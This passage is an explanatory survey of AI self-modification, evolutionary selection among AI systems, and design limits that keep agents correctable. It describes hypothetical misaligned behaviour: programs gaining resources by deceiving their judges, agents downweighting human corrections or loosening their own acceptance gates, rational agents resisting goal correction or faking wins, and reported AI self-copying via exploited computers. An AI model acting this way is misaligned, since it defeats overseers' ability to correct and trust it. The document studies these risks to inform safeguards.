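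Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people select for traits they want, such as obedience and lack of aggression. On this view, even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines, because customers can reject dangerous products. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that if highly capable systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those that resist being switched off.

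The domestication argument is strongest when the people choosing a system also suffer from its faults. For example, an airline that buys unsafe aircraft loses passengers. But a company whose agent quietly breaks the law may profit while other people are harmed, as in Hendrycks's example. Whether competition favours selfish systems therefore depends less on meeting Lewontin's conditions than on what buyers reward and whether they are legally liable for harm.

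### Can breeders lose control?

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the warning in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. They argued that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes two scenarios they distinguished. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

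Boudry replied in *PNAS* that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge the systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection to test scores. A company could then copy a dangerous system widely because it passed the tests.

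Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. That move would also require the copies to differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies and that affect how fast they spread. Identical copies can be a security problem, but selection cannot occur among them.

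The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. Müller and colleagues base their call for immediate regulation partly on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is grave. The principle is a reason to act early, but it does not help estimate when the danger will arrive. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators measure how evolvable a deployed system is, including the software around the model. Without such a measure, regulators would struggle to tell when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem.

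### A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

Breeding becomes harder to direct if AI systems, rather than people, design the next generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. The case resembles the engineering route in which an AI model writes the code that trains its successor, except that people no longer choose the design.

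Standard models of biological evolution assume small random mutations that later mutations can reverse. Harris instead uses a tree of possible programs. Each program designs its successors, which may differ greatly from it, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. This is plausible because the number of different programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

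People cannot choose what a program designs, but they can decide how much computing power its successors get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness, f. If Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n, and yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

The amount of a new program is the sum of contributions from all possible parents. Each parent contributes its own amount multiplied by its fitness and by the probability that it designs the new program. Computing power is limited, so only each program's share of the total matters.

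Suppose the first program has fitness 1 and designs A or B with equal probability. A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. B has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 2. Each program after the first has only one possible successor.

| Generation | Amount in A's line | Amount in B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
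| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 128 | 99% |

A person who compared A with B would have given A three times as much computing power, and A's line does lead at first. But B designs better successors, so its line takes over. Harris measures this potential with the lineage exponent:

gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Here Zₙ(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. The exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Harris proves that if two groups of programs make up the whole population and one has a reliably higher long-run growth rate, that group's share approaches 100%.

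Descendants can matter more than current fitness in biology too. In a standard model with two varying traits, suppose one type has a peak fitness of 10, but the peak is only as wide as a typical mutation. Most of its offspring are less fit, and its long-run growth factor is 3.8. Another type has a peak fitness of only 5, but its peak is ten times wider and its growth factor is 4.5, so it outcompetes the first. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. In Harris's model, however, a program's own design choices, rather than random mutation, determine what its descendants are like.

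### Does fitness have to rise?

Selection does not guarantee improvement in this model. If each program designs only one successor and every successor is worse, fitness can fall towards zero because people have no better program to fund.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which keeps the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Like the archive in the coding-agent experiments, locked copies prevent a bad redesign from destroying a good version. The second assumption is demanding because it requires an old program to remain as useful as ever, while customers often abandon last year's model when a better one appears.

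A program can gain fitness by deceiving people as well as by being useful to them. Suppose people allocate computing power according to their judgement of each program, and a program can gain up to 5 units of fitness by being useful and 1 more by deceiving its judges. A perfectly useful honest program has a fitness of 5, and an equally useful deceptive one has 6. If locked copies of the two start with equal shares, the deceptive program has 86% of the total after ten generations and 99% after 25. More generally, Harris proves that selection pushes both usefulness and deception to their maximums if programs can approach both maximums at once.

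He suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. This removes the reward for charming a judge, but a program might still cheat the test. Even a population with excellent average fitness could contain one program that causes a catastrophe.

The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs do not adjust their designs in response to people or to one another. The proofs would not cover a program that changed its behaviour whenever its judges changed their criteria. The theorems describe what happens as the number of generations grows without limit, so they do not predict when any of this would occur.

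### Can code persist because of its own effects?

An argument on LessWrong holds that selection can occur within a single AI system. Suppose the system maintains itself, replacing faulty hardware and choosing which code and data to keep. Every component has side effects that its designers never considered, and components accumulate if these effects make them more likely to survive. The system's behaviour shifts as if it had learned to preserve these components, although nobody wrote a learning procedure for that purpose. Supporters call this implicit learning.

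Selection can occur in an agent's memory file if the agent deletes any note it has not loaded for 30 days. The agent keeps loading a vague note such as "check the settings first" because it matches many tasks, but deletes a precise warning about the annual accounts, which matches only one task a year. After a year, the file contains mostly vague notes. The agent's own operation has changed how it will behave, without a population of whole agents or a score for vagueness.

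Notes do not need to reproduce for this to happen, because differences in how long they last are enough. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports the logic of the forum argument with simulations in which populations evolve by natural selection even though their members never reproduce. The paper is about the origin of life, so it does not indicate how strong the effect would be in software.

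The main objection is that engineers can prevent drift with redundancy and error correction. Suppose a program has a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. One copy would pick up about 1,000 errors per interval. If the system keeps three copies and restores each bit by majority vote, an error survives only when at least two copies have the same bit wrong. The chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, for each bit. Across the whole program, that is roughly one surviving error every 330 intervals, and more copies would make errors even rarer.

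Error correction defeats the argument where the variation comes from accidents. It doesn't help with the memory file, because the agent deleted the warning on purpose and a backup system would copy the shorter file. Error correction preserves whatever version the system treats as correct. A system that can learn or edit itself has to be able to update that version, and selection by side effects can act on the updates. An engineer could limit the drift by keeping a reference copy that the system cannot alter, but restoring it would discard any useful changes the system had made. No one has published a measurement of how fast a working AI system would drift in this way.

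### One system or many?

These processes differ in whether any existing system changes.

| Process | What selection acts on | Does an existing system change? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs an evolutionary algorithm on its own parts | Versions of its weights or scaffold | Yes, if it adopts the winner |
| Companies and customers choose between models | Whole models | No |
| AI systems design successors, and people allocate computing power | Lines of descent | No, although each successor may be very different |
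| A self-maintaining agent keeps some parts and discards others | Its notes, tools and code | Yes |

Only the first and last rows meet the definition of self-modification used here. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the old weight file stays the same, though customers may say the chatbot has changed. In Harris's model, a program that designs a successor also stays the same. As with Claude's edits to training code, the answer changes if the whole line of descent counts as one system.

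Selection among systems can still undo a designer's precautions. Suppose one company sells an agent that cannot edit its own scaffold, and a rival sells one that can. If the rival's agent does better work, customers may switch to it, and self-modifying agents would become more common even though the first company's agent never changed.

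## Which design choices do limit self-modification?

A company can limit which parts of its agent may change. The table compares six ways to do this, which a designer can combine.

| Design choice | What it removes | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolutionary search | Populations and archives of variants | Gradient descent, hill climbing, edits by a language model, engineering | Less reliable progress where scores mislead |
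| No write access to source code | Edits to the protected files | Changes to weights, and to notes or prompts outside those files | People must make every repair and improvement to the code |
| Frozen weights | Lasting change inside the network | Learning in context, notes, scaffold edits | New knowledge has to fit in a prompt or a memory file |
| Memory erased between tasks | Notes, skills and saved tools | Learning within a task, and anything stored elsewhere | The agent repeats work and mistakes |
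| Bounded model capacity | Functions outside a chosen family | Any change within the family | Some tasks need a richer family |
| Evaluation criterion the system cannot edit | Changes to the standard for keeping edits | Large changes that score well, and changes the test doesn't measure | A bad standard stays until people replace it |

Banning evolutionary search only makes some changes harder to find. The other choices restrict which changes are possible or permitted, but several have little effect on their own.

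### Closing one route and leaving another open

Suppose an agent learns that a client wants all measurements in metres. A training run could store this preference in the weights, or the agent could save a note, add a line to its standing prompt, or write a conversion tool. Freezing the weights prevents only the first of these changes, and erasing the notes leaves the prompt and the tool in place. "No write access to source code" is ambiguous, because it may protect the network's training code, the scaffold, or both.

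Even an agent with none of these routes could leave a comment in the client's project files and read it the following week. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, list other indirect routes, such as influencing the operator or exploiting bugs. They add that in a complex environment, a limited ability to self-modify might become almost unlimited over time. A designer who wants a firm limit therefore has to consider everything the agent can write to and later read, including things not usually thought of as part of the agent.

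### How to measure capacity

Capacity is the range of functions a learner could end up with. A common measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of classifiers, which are functions that answer yes or no to each input. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible pattern of answers, some member of the family gives exactly that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinite if there is no largest set.

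The threshold unit described earlier has four possible inputs. It can produce all eight patterns of answers on any three of them, but not all sixteen patterns on all four, because it can't compute XOR. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. Adding the hidden layer raises it to 4, the maximum for four inputs.

When a learner has higher capacity, fitting its training data well is weaker evidence that it will do well on new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this seems useful. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1. At degree 49, the learner can match any labels on 50 different numbers, even labels chosen by coin flip, so a perfect score on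 those 50 is no reason to trust its answer on the next one. Yet no increase in degree along the way makes the best available fit worse, and many would improve it.

### The capacity theorem

Wang and colleagues worked out when an agent that changes its own design can still learn reliably from examples. They use a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). It requires that, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within ε of the lowest error rate in its hypothesis family, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is distribution-free if the same number is enough whatever process generates the examples.

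An agent's rule for accepting edits determines which families of classifiers it could ever reach. Merge all of these into one large family, G. The theorem is then:

distribution-free learning is possible if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite number K

The cap has to apply to the merged family, G. Suppose each version of an agent contains a single fixed classifier. Each version then has VC dimension 0, because one classifier can't give two different answers to the same input. But if the agent can switch between infinitely many versions, G may contain every possible pattern of answers. Choosing a version then carries the same risk as choosing a polynomial of unlimited degree.

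The proof applies two classical results to G. If K exists, then with enough examples the measured error is close to the true error for every classifier in G at once, so no version is likely to look much better than it is. If K doesn't exist, G shatters arbitrarily large sets, so for any number of examples, there is some source of data that the agent will fail to learn from.

The number of examples needed is roughly

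m = C × (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where C is a constant that Wang and colleagues don't specify, and the formula leaves out factors that grow slowly. Take C = 1 for illustration and δ = 0.05, so that ln(1/δ) is about 3. For a cap of 10 and a margin of ten percentage points, m is 13/0.01, or 1,300. The table repeats this for larger caps and also shows the margin for an agent that has 10,000 examples.

| Cap K | Examples needed for a ten-point margin | Margin with 10,000 examples |
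|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,300 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 10,300 | 10.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100,300 | 31.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000,300 | 100 points |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a margin of 100 percentage points guarantees nothing. An agent that kept enlarging its design without collecting more data would therefore lose any useful guarantee while its capacity was still finite.

### A rule with two gates

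Wang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting edits that keeps the guarantee. The designer first chooses a family with a cap suited to the amount of data. An edit passes the capacity gate if the new version stays within that family. It passes the validation gate if the error on a separate set of examples falls by at least

2ε_V + τ

Here ε_V is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the true improvement the designer requires. The gap counts twice because the old version's measured error may be too high while the new version's is too low.

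With a cap of 10, 10,000 validation examples and the same assumptions as before, ε_V is 3.6 points. If τ is one point, the measured error has to fall by 8.2 points. Every edit that passes both gates then very probably lowers the true error by at least one point. If the true error starts at 30% and the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most 20 edits.

This validation gate is strict enough that the average working edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's full SWE-bench run, a gain of 1.1 points, would fail it. A designer could lower the threshold by collecting more validation examples, but halving ε_V takes four times as many.

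### What the theorem does not cover

Any agent on a computer with fixed storage meets the theorem's condition. Shattering k inputs takes at least 2ᵏ different classifiers, so a family whose classifiers can each be described in b bits has a VC dimension of at most b. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. If K is that number, then by the formula above the agent needs about 11 trillion examples to get within ten points. A finite cap is therefore useful only if it is small compared with the amount of data.

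Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn well from far less data than such formulas require. They argue, however, that a fixed network's success is poor evidence about a learner that can keep accepting larger designs. This is a fair reason to want a guarantee, but it doesn't show that an agent without one will learn badly.

The proofs also assume that examples come independently from one unchanging source, an assumption that fails when an agent chooses its own tasks. Wang and colleagues analyse one kind of change at a time, but an agent that edits its tools, memory and learning rule together needs a single cap that covers all the combinations. Calculating such a cap for a realistic agent is still an open problem.

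For safety, the theorem's largest gap is that it addresses only whether a system can learn, not what it will do. The agent described earlier, which scores plans on speed and safety, has only two adjustable numbers and a very small capacity, but changing those numbers can still make it prefer the dangerous plan.

A limit can also be too tight for learning. Suppose the task is to find a cut-off k, where the answer is yes for whole numbers from k upwards. The VC dimension is only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn the task by remembering the smallest number it has seen with the answer yes. But a learner with ten memory states can represent at most ten cut-offs, while k could be any whole number. Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of memory states is enough. Restricting memory can therefore prevent a system from learning a task that a cap on capacity alone would allow.

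### Can people still correct the agent?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, build on the theorem to argue that safety depends on whether an agent remains correctable after it changes itself. They call this property teachability, and divide a self-modifying agent into five parts:

- what it can represent
- how new evidence changes it
- which edits to itself it accepts
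- what it remembers
- what it treats as reward

The theorem paper used a different list of five parts: the learning rule, the representation, the architecture, the computing substrate and the procedure for approving edits. The newer list adds reward because it covers safety as well as learning. Wang and colleagues argue that current safety methods mostly address reward and memory, and that an agent free to edit the other three parts on the newer list could make those methods ineffective.

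Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, each with a weight of 1. It then edits its learning rule to reduce the weight of corrections to 0.1. Each correction now has a tenth of its former effect, but the agent's work may look as good as ever, so someone who tested only its current behaviour would miss the change. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest giving the agent a standard batch of corrections after each self-edit, measuring how much its behaviour changes, and rejecting the edit if the effect falls below a set level.

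Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they call a toy example, offers weak support. They trained one small classifier up to a fixed budget and another to 2.4 times that budget. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same small correction, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 points in the first classifier and 0.44 in the second. This 0.06-point difference is far smaller than the spread of the results, which was more than 0.3 points for each. Neither classifier edited its own learning rule, so the experiment tests longer training, not self-modification.

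They also answer the objection that hard limits on behaviour are safer than teachability. They agree that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but point out that blocking a harmful action now doesn't ensure that a later correction will work.

### Who guards the gate?

The two gates and a teachability test are of little use if the agent can edit them. The agent might loosen the capacity gate, for example, to let through other edits that raise the score. The theorem paper gives three remedies: make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require every edit to the gate to pass a further gate. With the last remedy, the further gate also needs protection, and Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this regress.

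In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues faced the same regress while trying to remove limits. A fixed program can improve an agent only within the bounds of its own design, and adding another program to improve the improver moves the limit up one level. They made the improver itself editable instead, but in their main experiments they still fixed the language model, the tests and the selection rule. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on their system, also fixes all three.

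Someone has to decide which part of the agent stays fixed, because judging a change requires a standard that the change doesn't alter. If the designers don't choose this fixed core, the agent may end up judging a change by a standard it has just rewritten.

A fixed core can also prevent ordinary faults. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program of the same name whose control loop was stored in a form it could edit. The loop chose a topic, then a task, then a rule to apply. Lenat had hoped the program would improve this code, but its attempts always led to bugs. The benefits he did see came from making the control code readable, which let EURISKO explain what it was doing, notice rules that ran too slowly, and detect when it might be in an endless loop.

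Lenat blamed the bugs partly on the program's poor understanding of programming, so a current language model would probably introduce fewer. His experience still suggests the simple compromise of letting an agent read its core but not modify it.

### A fixed test limits direction more than extent

An evaluation criterion that the agent can't edit prevents what Koch calls evaluative change, but still allows structural change. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could have replaced every line of their scaffold, as long as the result still ran and could edit code. The tests influenced which versions became parents, but not how much each version differed from the last.

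The test doesn't select for or against properties it doesn't measure. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve 48 of 60 tasks, but one has stopped keeping a log of its actions. Their scores are equal, so the version with the log has no advantage, and a later edit may remove logging for good. Designers can add a check for logging, but they have to anticipate the need for it.

Self-improving agents have also raised their evaluation scores without making the intended improvement. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that flawed evaluation data can leave defects that often persist in later versions. If an agent cannot edit its evaluation criterion, people therefore need to be able to revise it.

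### Would the agent choose to modify itself?

All these limits concern what an agent is able or permitted to change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) instead asked which changes an agent would choose if it could make any change to itself at any time. The answer depends on how the agent applies its utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

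Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and values winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum value of 1. Suppose that before the change it expects an average value of 0.6 per game and values each game 10% less than the one before. Its future games are then worth ten times the average in total, or 6. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and might win only one game in twenty.

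If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, the change is worth 10 and it goes ahead. If it judges the future by its present utility function, the change is worth only 0.5 and it declines. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent:

| Type | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Seeks changes that make its goal trivial | It may come to care only about survival |
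| Ignorant | Its present one, but it assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now | Indifferent | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one, and it predicts how a change would affect its choices | Avoids changes that would harm its present goal | It resists correction by its designers |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that a realistic agent makes only changes that leave every later version acting as well as the original, judged by the original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster. So an agent can have unlimited ability to modify itself and no motive to change its goal, while a hedonistic agent has that motive but can't act on it without write access.

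The proof doesn't make realistic agents safe. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will try to stop them from changing that goal. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it has a reason to switch that learning off. The agent might also tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, since this changes what the agent observes and not the agent itself. It's also unclear which type, if any, describes an agent built on a language model, whose goals nobody has written down as a function.

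The result also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that small errors can grow. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the worst-case loss after t steps is

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 1.75 by step 50 and 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have earned. Because of discounting, a loss of 1.75 that is 49 steps ahead counts as only 0.01 today, so the agent may accept an edit that leads to it.

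Other errors don't build up like this. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the loss never exceeds 0.2. These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Their result is a good reason not to rely on the agent's motives alone, since restricted write access and human correction could each stop an error from growing.

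### Would strict limits cripple a general system?

One LessWrong commenter compared switching off self-modification to a lobotomy. Zhang and colleagues make the milder claim that fixed, hand-written improvement procedures limit how fast a system can get better. Their results outside coding support this, since agents with a fixed editing part did much worse there. Editing parts that had developed on paper review and robot design also helped produce better agents for a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. A ban on changing the editing part would have prevented this gain.

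In coding, however, hyperagents improved only about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed prompt. Keeping the procedure fixed seems to do little to limit improvement where people already know how to direct it.

Other limits reduce performance by varying amounts. A ban on new tools would have lowered Live-SWE-agent's score by about three points. Erasing memory can have a larger effect, since the agent with stored routines in the Agent Workflow Memory experiment scored twelve points higher than the best similar agent. All these experiments were short and used fixed sets of tasks, so a limit may reduce performance more over years of varied work.

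Wang and colleagues accept that keeping an agent correctable may reduce its performance. They compare the loss to that of a driver who gives up a little speed to leave enough braking distance for surprises. The comparison is reasonable for high-stakes uses, but nobody can yet quantify the harm that keeping an agent correctable would prevent.

The case is strongest for preventing agents from changing the evaluation criterion and the gates. Agents have made large gains without being able to edit their tests, and a gate that an agent can rewrite offers no guarantee. The case for erasing all memory is weaker because erasure has greater drawbacks and the agent can still store information in its surroundings.

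A language model with frozen weights, no memory between tasks and no write access to its scaffold can still write software and answer questions on most subjects, so the word "lobotomy" exaggerates what current systems would lose. But such a model can't get better at a particular job over several months. A designer could restore part of that ability by letting the agent propose notes and tools, with a person approving each one before the agent can reuse it.
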